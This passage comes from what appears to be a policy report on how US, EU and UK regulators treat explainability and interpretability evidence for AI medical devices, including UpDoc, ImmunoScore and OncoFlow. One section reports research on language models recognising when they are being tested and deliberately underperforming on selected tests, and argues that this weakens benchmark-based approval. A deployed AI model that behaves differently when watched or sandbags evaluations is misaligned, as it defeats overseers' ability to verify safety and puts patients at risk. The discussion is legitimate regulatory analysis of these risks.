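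2. Laboratory-style testing of how the output responds to small errors in the inputs and to missing values, and whether a higher score always means a higher risk.
3. Software verification, validation and hazard analysis.
4. A human factors assessment showing that the intended users can use the device safely and interpret its results correctly.
5. Information on the screen that users need to interpret the output.
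6. Labelling that covers the development data, test results, inputs, outputs and situations in which the device may perform worse.
7. A plan for checking performance after the device goes on sale, including ways of finding out why it has changed.

None of these requires the maker to explain an individual score. Information needed to "interpret the output" could include SHAP values, but the regulation specifies only summaries of data and results and a description of inputs and outputs. A competitor could probably comply without listing the measurements that raised and lowered the risk.

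The FDA's order lists overreliance and incorrect interpretation as risks to health. The measures against them are human factors assessment, labelling and the information on the screen. The human factors requirement is stricter than anything in the exemption, where the agency recommends usability testing only in some cases. A maker has to show that users understand the result, but doesn't have to show that anyone understands how the forest produces it. As *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) records, the FDA published final guidance in May 2026 on what to submit about human factors assessments.

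### How UpDoc keeps the dose out of the language model

A random forest with 22 inputs is a fairly simple kind of AI. UpDoc, an assistant for people who take insulin, uses a language model to talk to patients, and its maker describes it as the first cleared device to do so. It reached the market through a 510(k) submission, K253281. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare such submissions, gives the clearance date as 23 December 2025 and describes what the FDA cleared as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside".

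Deterministic means that the same inputs always give the same result. The language model handles the conversation, and a separate component carries out the dosing instructions the patient's physician has set. A hypothetical instruction might be to add two units of insulin if the morning glucose reading has been above 130 for three days, and to subtract four if any reading falls below 70. A physician can read that rule, disagree with it and change it. An FDA reviewer can check that the software applies it correctly at 129, 130 and 131. Neither needs to examine the language model, because it does not choose the dose.

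The insulin assistant is like the kidney-failure program in the FDA's guidance, but with a chat interface, and a physician can review its dosing logic for the same reason.

The language model can still cause a wrong dose. If a patient reports three readings of 118 and the model passes them on as 180, the protocol adds two units, as its rule requires for readings of 180. A trace of the model's internals might show how the error arose, but reading the numbers back to the patient would catch it much sooner. The model might also miss a mention of chest pain while a patient is reporting a glucose reading. No dosing rule covers that, so the FDA would need evidence about how the model behaves in conversation.

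The design also works only if a physician can write the rule in advance. Physicians can do this for insulin because dose adjustments are already based on numbers. It would be harder for Ruth's software if its value came from detecting something in her notes that no guideline mentions.

### What the 2025 draft guidance asks for

On 7 January 2025, the FDA (2025) issued draft guidance for all makers of devices with AI software, covering everything from design to monitoring after sale. It recommends that submissions describe each model's inputs, outputs and architecture, and how the developers trained and tuned it. The ImmunoScore summary already contained most of this information.

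The draft treats transparency largely as giving users important information in a form they can understand. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* reproduces the draft's table of recommended documents, which includes the user interface, labelling, risk assessment and data management. The draft's appendices cover how to design for transparency and include an example model card.

An assessor with all these documents would know how a model was built and how it performed, but not necessarily why it produced a given output. The draft guidance is also non-binding. When the agency asked for views on generative AI in August 2026, its announcement did not mention the draft, so a maker would need to check whether a final version has replaced it.

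### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about devices that use AI to produce new text, images or other content. Such a device can accept almost any question and may answer the same one differently on different days. The FDA stresses on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set expectations for evidence in future submissions. Comments closed on 19 October.

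The paper proposes a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. In the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on both axes, while telling a patient how to adjust their insulin is high risk, even though the software only supplies information. An instruction still counts as an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor."

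Reviewability has a small role in this grid. The FDA suggests that software for patients may belong higher on the consequences axis because patients cannot check the output. It treats this lack of review as an added risk that calls for more evidence, rather than as a requirement the software has failed. It is unclear how much more evidence would be needed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency did not say what testing it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

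For evidence before sale, the FDA borrows from the way doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests, which the agency calls benchmarking, and then show that it works in something closer to practice. The benchmarks have ten elements:

| Group | Elements | Example of what a test would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; expressing uncertainty | Sending a patient to hospital too late, or too readily |
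| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Correct doses for a patient's weight and kidney function |
| Generalisability | Reliability; performance in different groups | The same advice when a question is reworded |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using other software safely | Stopping for a person before an irreversible step |

As Innolitics describes them, all ten elements concern what the device does, so a maker could pass every one without examining the model's activations. The test for the uncertainty element checks the model's answers for false confidence. This element comes closest to a question about the model's internals, since one might also want to know whether the model represents uncertainty that its answers don't express.

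Clinical confirmation, the next stage, could take five forms. The maker could run the device on past patients' data, run it in a clinic with its output hidden from staff, have it talk to actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The FDA wants the tests to cover the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, not just the underlying model.

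Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that all this is essentially the verification and validation device makers already do, under new names. Her stronger objection is that the paper does not explain how makers should decide what counts as passing. They could compare the suggestion for Ruth's infection with a guideline, but an open-ended conversation may have many acceptable answers. The FDA suggests using the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician as the standard, and neither concerns how the device reached its answer.

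The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It has a commercial interest in cheaper submissions, but it makes a serious argument that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. But such a failure may not be noticed until it has harmed a patient.

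### Could a master file hold a circuit?

Many devices will run on a language model from another company, and the device maker may not know how that company trained or tested it. To address this, the FDA has proposed a master file for foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. A model's developer could voluntarily send the FDA confidential information about it, and device makers could, with permission, refer to the file without seeing it.

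Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what a file might contain: the architecture, the sources of training data, known limitations and failure modes, results on health benchmarks and in subgroups, safeguards, promises about updates, and whether audit logs are available. Evidence about the model's internal mechanisms is not on the list, but nothing in the idea rules it out, and it would fit naturally under "failure modes." If the developer found a feature that responds to a drug's brand name and makes the model more likely to recommend that drug, it could report this to the FDA, which could then ask the device maker to test generic and brand names side by side.

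A master file would suit this evidence quite well in some ways. The company with access to the model's internals would send the file directly to an assessor, and because the file would be confidential, the company would have one less reason to withhold the analysis.

The file would also have limits. The device maker adds its own instructions, medical documents and safeguards, and may train the model further, so a circuit found in the original model might behave differently in the device. An update could also make the analysis outdated. The file is voluntary, and the FDA asks what would make it useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that reports an embarrassing feature could lose customers to a competitor that never looked for such features.

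A confidential file would not help meet Criterion 4, because Ruth's doctor couldn't read it. It also wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

### Is it a mistake to ask for explained internals?

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that authorising a system for use should depend on what they call calibrated verification. They accept that evidence from inside a model can be valuable, but they consider it a fallacy to make such evidence the decisive condition for authorisation.

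They argue, first, that AI ability is uneven. In one experiment, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but on a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who did not. An authority should therefore approve a particular use rather than a model in general, and an account of the model's internals does not settle whether that use is safe. Second, they argue that societies already license experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. No one asks for a theory of how a surgeon thinks, but she needs training, exams, supervision and insurance, and she can lose her licence.

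They propose six conditions. The approval should cover a defined use, someone independent should be able to check the outputs, and someone should monitor the system after release. A named party should be accountable, the people affected should be able to challenge a decision, and the authority should be able to withdraw approval. Each condition v scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if not, and the overall result is the lowest score:

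VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A sepsis tool that met every condition except monitoring would average 5/6, but its VC would be 0 and it should not go into use. They identify monitoring as the weak point in American medicine, citing a review in which only 62 of 692 FDA-authorised AI devices (9.0%) had a prospective study for surveillance after sale. The special controls for sepsis software at least require a plan for such surveillance.

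This is a nearly accurate description of what the FDA does. The agency authorised the ImmunoScore because of its results, and it did not require explanations of the output from UpDoc's language model. It is hard to find anyone in US device regulation committing the fallacy. Opinions within the agency differ, though. Citeline's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI’s Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?* reports that officials responsible for drugs and biological products thought unexplainable models could be acceptable, while the chief medical officer, Hilary Marston, worried that reviewers, who like to redo analyses, could not do so with a black box.

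The first step of the argument weakens the comparison with surgeons. An exam works for surgeons because people who have some of the necessary abilities tend to have the others. Someone who can explain how to remove a gallbladder and has done it under supervision is unlikely to forget which side of the body it is on. If AI ability is as uneven as Konrad and colleagues believe, a good result on a hundred cases is less informative about the next one. They would answer that the approved use should be narrow and the monitoring close. Those limits help, but even a narrow conversation about insulin could include a great many different sentences.

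Testing also has limits, because ruling out rare failures takes either very large studies or some other kind of evidence. None of the 232 low-risk patients in the ImmunoScore study died in hospital, yet the upper bound of the confidence interval for their death rate was 1.58%. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) calls explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" and argues that rigorous clinical validation alone cannot prevent that loss. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) argues more mildly that safety depends on both explainability and performance, so makers should turn some of their safety requirements into explanation requirements.

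The most serious problem for calibrated verification is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Konrad and colleagues cite evidence of this themselves. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an accuracy score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and people scored 0.92. Other researchers showed that language models can be prompted or trained to deliberately do worse on selected tests. If a device can recognise a benchmark, a good result may not carry over to patients. More benchmarks would not solve this problem, and hidden monitoring in clinics would solve it only after the device is released.

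Konrad and colleagues reply that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They argue against requiring it for every system, partly because finding a problem inside a model does not mean anyone can correct it. This answer is sensible, but it concedes a lot. An authority can refuse a model without being able to repair it. If internal evidence is the only reliable way to find out whether a model's test results can be trusted, then verifying that model depends on it.

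Test recognition is a concern for language models like the one that talks to UpDoc's patients, but not for the ImmunoScore, a locked random forest whose 22 input measurements don't show whether it is being used in a trial or on a ward. The FDA could reasonably ask the language model's developer to look for signs of test recognition and put the results in a master file. Finding no signs would be informative only if the same method had detected test recognition in models deliberately trained to show it.

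## European law on interpreting the output of AI medical devices

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption. Software that advises a doctor on treating an individual patient is a medical device there, even if the doctor can review everything the advice is based on. Ruth Ellison's antibiotic software would have to meet the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. A version launched after 2 August 2028 would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

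### One assessor for two laws

The MDR puts devices in class I, IIa, IIb or III, from the lowest risk to the highest. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or above, so a notified body has to assess it before the manufacturer can declare that it complies. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities designate for this work.

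An AI device is high-risk under the AI Act if it needs that outside assessment and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of one. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states on device law, covers how the two laws interact in guidance document 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025). The guidance counts AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk, but excludes most of class I and any software that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's conditions for such devices. If a hospital built Ruth's software itself under those conditions, the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply, even though her doctor might see the same screen.

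The manufacturer prepares one technical file for both the MDR and the AI Act. The notified body audits the company's quality management, reviews the file and carries out inspections. For the MDR, it reviews clinical evidence that the device is safe and works as intended, and documents describing how the software processes inputs and generates outputs. The AI Act adds checks on matters such as training data, automatic logs, transparency and human oversight.

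A product can go on sale without anyone outside the company having read its file. MDCG confirms that the MDR's sampling rules still apply, so a notified body can review representative devices in classes IIa and IIb instead of every one.

When a notified body does review a file, it can ask for further evidence or tests. If all other reasonable ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient, Annex VII of the AI Act also lets it make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters. MDCG lists this provision among those that apply to medical devices. An assessor could use that access to look for evidence about the model's internal mechanisms, but the provision doesn't require anyone to do so, and few device assessors are likely to have the skills.

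### What the AI Act says about a model's reasoning

The AI Act does not mention activations, features or circuits. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current wording of the provisions that come closest to doing so. In the table, "invited" means that a provision allows evidence from inside the model but does not require it.

| Provision | Main reader | What it calls for | Internal evidence |
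|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1) | Hospital or clinic | Output that it can interpret and use appropriately | Invited, faintly |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Clinician overseeing the system | The ability to interpret the output correctly | Invited |
| Annex IV, 2(b) | Notified body | General logic, design choices, relevance of parameters | Invited; required on one strict reading |
| Annex IV, 2(e) | Notified body | An assessment of what deployers need to interpret the output | Invited |
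| Annex IV, 2(g) | Notified body | Test data, accuracy measures and signed reports | Irrelevant |

Article 13(1) of the EU AI Act requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The Act doesn't define "interpret". A doctor can interpret a blood pressure reading without knowing how the machine turns vibrations in the cuff into a number, because she knows what the number measures, how accurate it is and what is normal. If the Act uses the word in this sense, the Sepsis ImmunoScore's four risk categories, with the share of patients in each who had sepsis, would give a doctor most of what she needs to interpret its output, and evidence from inside the model would add nothing.

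MDCG takes a more demanding view. It says manufacturers must ensure deployers can understand "the logic, limitations, and behaviour of AI components", and it describes explainability as a binding obligation. The text of Article 13 doesn't quite support this. It mentions explaining an output only once, in the list of what the instructions for use must contain. The manufacturer must describe the system's capabilities for providing information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so the manufacturer of a system without those capabilities has nothing to describe. MDCG accepts that its guidance is not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what EU law means. A manufacturer would still be unwise to ignore the guidance, since MDCG wrote it partly for notified bodies.

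Article 13(2) is more useful for faithfulness. It requires the instructions to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information". If a manufacturer tells a hospital in the instructions that a highlighted list shows why the software chose nitrofurantoin, but the list does not reflect the computation, the instructions are incorrect. To make that claim safely, the manufacturer needs evidence that the list is faithful, and for a neural network some of that evidence could come from inside the model. The manufacturer could also avoid the problem by making a weaker claim about the list.

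MDCG distinguishes the deployer in Article 13 from the professional who uses the device. A large hospital might employ a data scientist who could interpret an attribution graph, but that would not be enough for Article 14, which concerns the people the hospital assigns to oversight. In a clinic, they will usually be people like Ruth's doctor. The manufacturer has to enable them to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

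This provision is the Act's clearest support for using interpretability research, but the support is weak. The words "for example" make the tools optional, and everything in Article 14(4) applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act also doesn't make clear whether "available" means available to the manufacturer or to the doctor on her screen. If it means the manufacturer, the duty could grow as research advances. Article 8 supports that possibility because it requires compliance to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI. Methods whose validity researchers still dispute probably don't meet that description yet.

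Point 2(b) of Annex IV covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" has its engineering meaning here, the manufacturer of a large language model would have to explain what billions of numbers do, which nobody can.

The point opens with design specifications, so a more sensible reading is that "parameters" means the factors and settings the developers chose, such as whether to include kidney function. The Act's definition of training data gives this reading some support, because it uses the fuller phrase "learnable parameters" for the numbers set during training, though "parameters" alone could cover both.

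Even the sensible reading requires information the developers may not have. Developers choose how much each factor counts in a point score, but training determines this in a neural network, so the manufacturer has to find out afterwards. It could do this from outside the model, with SHAP values like those on the ImmunoScore's screen, or from inside, with gradients or circuits. General logic also has to hold across patients, so an attribution graph for one prompt would be poor evidence of it. A circuit would belong in the file only if a second analyst could find it too.

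Point 2(e) covers the "technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs". The manufacturer has to decide what a doctor needs and defend that decision to the notified body. The manufacturer of Ruth's software might conclude that a link to the guideline and a note of missing test results are enough. The wording does not rule this out, but an assessor could reasonably ask how the company knows that doctors interpret the output correctly with only the link and the note.

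Small and medium-sized companies, and since July 2026 somewhat larger ones, may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form that notified bodies must accept. A small company making AI devices could therefore give an assessor less information about a model's logic than the full Annex IV list would require.

### Whether patients can use Article 86

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies to systems listed in Annex III, and a patient would use it against the hospital, not the manufacturer. Most AI medical devices are instead high-risk through Annex I, which lists the MDR among other product laws. The right therefore doesn't cover an ordinary AI medical device, and Ruth could not use it to ask about her antibiotic.

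Annex III does list some health-related systems: software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, software that prices health insurance, and emergency triage systems, which rank patients by how urgently they need care. A triage system can also be a medical device, in which case both routes apply.

The guidance on this overlap is confusing. MDCG was answering a question about which assessment procedure the manufacturer should follow when it concluded that, where both annexes apply, "Annex I alone should prevail". Taken literally, that conclusion could also mean that patients have the right under Article 86 only when the triage software is not a device. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also direct such products to the device procedure and do not mention Article 86.

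The European Commission consulted on draft classification guidelines in mid-2026. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reads the draft as applying both Annex I and Annex III to a triage device. The wording quoted in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026) is less explicit, because it places triage devices under Annex I if they meet the conditions but does not state that they leave Annex III. Patients probably keep their Article 86 right, since it depends on whether Annex III lists the system, and Annex III lists emergency triage whichever procedure the manufacturer followed.

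Some devices unrelated to triage may also be covered. Annex III includes biometric categorisation, meaning software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics inferred from data about their bodies or behaviour. According to Osborne Clarke, the draft's examples include a system that analyses how patients walk and sorts them into early or advanced stages of disease. The draft also treats heart traces and brain-wave recordings as biometric data. If the Commission keeps this approach, a patient might be entitled to an explanation when software uses her gait to stage her Parkinson's disease but not when it chooses her drugs, a difference that is hard to justify on medical grounds.

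Where the right applies, the hospital must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It might tell a patient that the software put her in the second most urgent group, mainly because of her breathing rate, and that a nurse agreed. The hospital needs good grounds for citing her breathing rate, but it doesn't need to show her anything from inside the model.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. For fully automated decisions, the other law to check is data protection law.

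### A formula, a circuit diagram and the "logic involved"

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which concerned a phone contract. The court held that neither a formula nor a step-by-step account is enough.

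The GDPR gives people a right to express their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it. The Court reasoned that they can't do this effectively if they don't understand the decision, so the company has to explain what it "actually applied" in terms the person can follow.

The toy network from earlier illustrates the difficulty with formulas. A clinic could give Ruth the whole model:

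y = 1.5 × max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1), with nitrofurantoin suggested if y is above 1

To learn anything from it, she would have to set x₁, the recent trimethoprim, to 0 and see that y falls from 3 to 0. Then she would have to restore x₁, set x₂, the hospital stay, to 0, and see that y falls only to 1.5. This would show her that the advice would have changed without the trimethoprim but not without the hospital stay. The clinic could tell her that directly, and the Court thought this kind of answer might be enough for a credit profile.

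Giving Ruth an attribution graph would work no better than giving her the formula. The graph resembles the step-by-step description that the Court found insufficient, and it would be too detailed for her. It also leaves out part of the computation, so it would not be detailed enough for the expert in Vienna, who wanted to check the calculation.

The diagram may still be useful because of the words "actually applied". Rerunning the software can't establish, for example, that the model treated the trimethoprim as a sign of resistance. As under the American exemption, a circuit that the company had tested by intervention could support such a claim. The company would give Ruth the claim in plain words and keep the diagram in case she challenged it.

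The company could not necessarily keep the diagram from a court by calling it a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the competing interests. It also held that Austria could not have a rule generally refusing access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. A judge might therefore examine a circuit diagram and still decide that the patient should see only a summary.

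Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so it usually doesn't apply to advice that a doctor considers first. But in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A patient could make a similar argument about a hospital whose staff almost always follow the software.

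### What changed in 2026, and what may change next

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed that date to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to its recitals, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

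A device already on the market by the 2028 date has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Patients could therefore encounter older AI devices for years without the protection of Articles 13 and 14.

The regulation lets existing notified bodies for medical devices assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission expires in January 2028, about six months before the requirements apply to devices, so the bodies will also need a designation under the AI Act.

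The regulation also allows the Commission to limit particular duties in the Act where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. The duties it can limit include those in Article 11, which requires the Annex IV file, and Articles 13 and 14. The Commission could probably justify removing some duplicated duties on risk management and instructions. It would find it harder to justify limiting duties that support a clinician's ability to interpret a model's output, because MDCG acknowledges that the device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems".

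A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 goes further and would revise the MDR to make device law the main rulebook for medical AI. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B of its Annex I. Lawmakers have to write the Act's requirements into the law for each type of product instead. The July regulation put machinery in Section B but left medical devices in Section A, so Articles 13 and 14 are still due to apply directly to medical devices. The plan was still a proposal when Eglovitch reported on it in June 2026. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, told her that the duties specific to AI would probably go into rules made under the MDR.

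The proposal could also affect which products count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke notes that changes to the MDR's classification of software may alter which products need a notified body. A product that no longer needed one would fall outside the high-risk category, and the AI Act would no longer require its manufacturer to give doctors an output they can interpret.

MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, favours moving devices out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. It argues that manufacturers already face a thorough assessment under device law and shouldn't have to meet overlapping requirements. Health campaigners fear that patients would lose protections written specifically for AI. The industry is right about the overlap, since both laws require risk management, testing, documentation and monitoring after sale. But the campaigners have the better case on interpretability,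 because if lawmakers move devices before writing replacements for Articles 13 and 14 of the Act, no EU device rule will expressly require manufacturers to help doctors interpret an AI model's output.

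## A cancer treatment tool in the British regulator's test programme

British device law has no equivalent of Criterion 4 or Article 13. The MHRA acknowledges in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) that the main legislation, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, does not deal with explainability, transparency or interpretability. Hospitals already use devices that nobody can fully explain, including in high-risk settings. Anyone in Britain who wants to know how software reached a recommendation therefore has to rely on technical standards and any guidance the MHRA writes.

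The MHRA is using the AI Airlock to help decide what to put in that guidance. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator and companies test products together outside the normal approval process. The pilot began in 2024 and drew 40 applications. The MHRA took on five companies, and four finished. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, the two phases completed so far included 11 companies in total.

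One company in the pilot, OncoFlow, makes software of the same name that suggests cancer treatments. It was assigned the problem of explainability, and the workshop in March 2025 used its product as the main example. Neither the workshop record nor the pilot report is formal guidance. MHRA staff did not review the companies' technical files or see their test data, so the results for OncoFlow are essentially the company's own.

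### How OncoFlow chooses a treatment

In the NHS, a team of specialists usually meets to decide how to treat a patient with cancer. Before the meeting, someone has to gather the scan reports, biopsy results and current guidelines. OncoFlow automates much of this with two models. The first reads the reports and fills in a structured summary, including tumour size and the status of HER2, a protein that some breast cancers produce too much of and that certain drugs target. The second matches the summary to treatment guidelines.

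The company tested three designs for these tasks: hand-written text-matching rules, a language model, and a hybrid that used rules for simple items like dates and a language model for the rest. It had 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at Barts Health, a London hospital group, and set aside a tenth of them for testing.

The rules could extract dates and numbers but did badly at connecting findings across reports written in different styles. The best language model, DeepSeek R1, helped raise accuracy to 90%. The readable rules were clearly worse at reading free text, so an earlier MHRA finding that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth does not hold for this task.

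Rules failed at treatment matching too, so the company used retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds the guideline passages closest to the patient's summary and adds them to the language model's prompt. The model uses these passages to write its suggestion. The best version found the relevant guidelines from Europe and from NICE, which issues treatment guidelines for England, 92% of the time, and it matched drug protocols with 100% accuracy.

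These figures are encouraging, but they measure separate steps. If 90% and 92% applied to whole cases and the errors were independent, both steps would be right for about 83% of patients. A model can also recommend the wrong drug even when given the right page. The MHRA reports a hallucination rate of 3.4% and a risk of confident but unsupported suggestions for rare tumours. When a report did not give the tumour's grade, the software wrote "Not Reported" instead of guessing. This made summaries less complete but let the specialists see what was missing.

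OncoFlow uses a language model to suggest matching treatments, unlike UpDoc, the insulin assistant, where a fixed protocol sets the dose. The company wrote clinical rules into the prompt of OncoFlow's extraction model, but a language model can fail to follow its prompt. A reviewer can therefore read OncoFlow's rules and guidelines and still not know how the software used them.

### Three ways to explain the same suggestion

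The workshop compared three kinds of explanation. One was the *explainability statement*, a written description of how the whole product works. OncoFlow and the MHRA developed one that covers the software's functions, its risks and the AI behind it. A hospital can learn from it that the software matches patient data to NICE guidelines, but the statement is the same for every patient. Delegates thought existing statements lacked detail about how users would interpret the information, and suggested that the MHRA endorse a standard template.

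*Model reasoning* is a display of the steps from a patient's data to a recommendation, as text or a flowchart. OncoFlow's developers found errors easier to trace after they added a feature that made the model explain its steps. Delegates expected clinicians to read the steps slowly at first and faster with practice. They wanted the display to show any gaps in the data. They pointed out that a model working only from records would miss things a patient had told her doctor, such as not wanting chemotherapy.

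*Quantitative approaches* give each piece of input a number for its influence on the output. OncoFlow used SHAP, the method behind the lists on the Sepsis ImmunoScore's screen, and applied it to words. Suppose a scan report contains the phrase "no metastasis", meaning that the cancer has not spread. The analyst hides one or both words and records the model's score for "metastasis present". These scores are invented:

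| Words the model receives | Score for "metastasis present" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "no" | 0.06 |
| "metastasis" | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.04 |

If the analyst restores "metastasis" first, the score rises by 0.80. If "no" is already there, restoring "metastasis" lowers the score by 0.02. The average of the two changes is the word's SHAP value:

φ(metastasis) = (0.80 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.39

Restoring "no" first lowers the score by 0.04, and restoring it second lowers it by 0.86:

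φ(no) = (−0.04 − 0.86) / 2 = −0.45

The values add up (0.10 + 0.39 − 0.45 = 0.04), and the model's result is correct for this report. But a bar chart of the values would show "metastasis" pushing strongly towards a diagnosis of spread, even though the patient's cancer has not spread. It would not show that "no" cancels "metastasis". OncoFlow also used SHAP-IQ, an extension that scores combinations of inputs. Here it would give the pair an interaction of −0.82, which is the effect of the two words together minus the sum of their separate effects.

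In OncoFlow's tests, distant metastasis and HER2 status had the most influence on the extraction model. For treatment suggestions, the company used LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the results. Lymph node involvement and tumour size ranked near the top for influence. An oncologist would want the software to use all four factors, which is reassuring, but a model can use the right facts in the wrong way.

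Delegates noticed that SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining, and suggested comparing the results of several methods. Agreement between SHAP and LIME would be weak evidence, because both work by altering the model's inputs, without using its internal workings, and could share the same faults.

### What the audiences wanted, and what the standard asks for

According to the MHRA workshop record, regulators need proof that a product is safe and enough detail about its decisions to judge its safety. Clinicians need to know whether a suggestion fits accepted practice. Patients mostly don't want technical detail, but they need to understand how a decision about their health was made so they can consent to treatment. Delegates also discussed using one AI system to check another. Some warned that this could be unsafe, and one asked how to tell which system was right if the two disagreed, or what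 would happen if both were wrong.

OncoFlow also surveyed 16 clinicians. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the inputs and the algorithm's logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning and three were satisfied with a brief summary. Fifteen valued knowing how the model weighted clinical factors. Only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any reasoning. The sample is very small, and the survey did not test whether seeing the reasoning helps clinicians catch errors. Still, the answers suggest that clinicians want to see it, which makes its accuracy more important.

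The closest thing to a British rule on reviewable software reasoning is BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a standard that applies general device risk management to machine learning. It defines explainability as a system's ability to present the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. Where possible, the explanation should include feature weightings. "Feature" here means an input, such as cholesterol or blood pressure, not a pattern in a model's activations. A manufacturer could therefore calculate the weightings with SHAP, without examining the network's internal workings.

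Weightings are hard to give for software that reads free text, because it has no fixed list of inputs to weight. OncoFlow's two-model design partly solves this, because the first model fills in a summary of named items, and the company can measure how much each one influences the second model. But if the first model misreads the HER2 result, an explanation of the second model's suggestion could be completely accurate about how that model used the summary, even though the summary is wrong about the patient.

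Under the standard, a manufacturer whose system is too opaque to explain fully should justify the opacity and add suitable mitigations. OncoFlow's measures included traffic-light warnings on uncertain outputs, review by clinicians, and a log of recommendations and source documents. This approach is realistic, since requiring a full explanation would rule out every product built on a language model. It also means a manufacturer can follow the standard without anyone knowing how the model reached its output.

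### What the MHRA's advisers have recommended since

The pilot report recommends that future guidance call for explanations suited to the clinical question, the risk and the time available. Where appropriate, software should show what informed a decision and what it left out. The report suggests model reasoning as one way to do this. It also recommends that guidance encourage retrieval-augmented generation, partly because of results from another pilot product, SmartGuideline, which answered 436 medical questions from NICE guidelines with no hallucinations. ChatGPT-4o without retrieval produced 23.

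A national commission set up by the MHRA as an independent adviser published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new AI models would start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and gain fuller authorisation by performing safely. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information and stronger enforcement powers. None of these main proposals requires evidence from inside a model. As in the FDA's discussion paper, trust would depend on a record of results.

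HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission called for user-centred design and transparency for device users. The commission also found that manufacturers declare many AI products to be class I, the lowest-risk class, and register them themselves. No outside assessor would review an explanation of such a product.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the next Airlock phase will deal with monitoring after sale. The programme may therefore not return to explainability for some time.

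### Whether the displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

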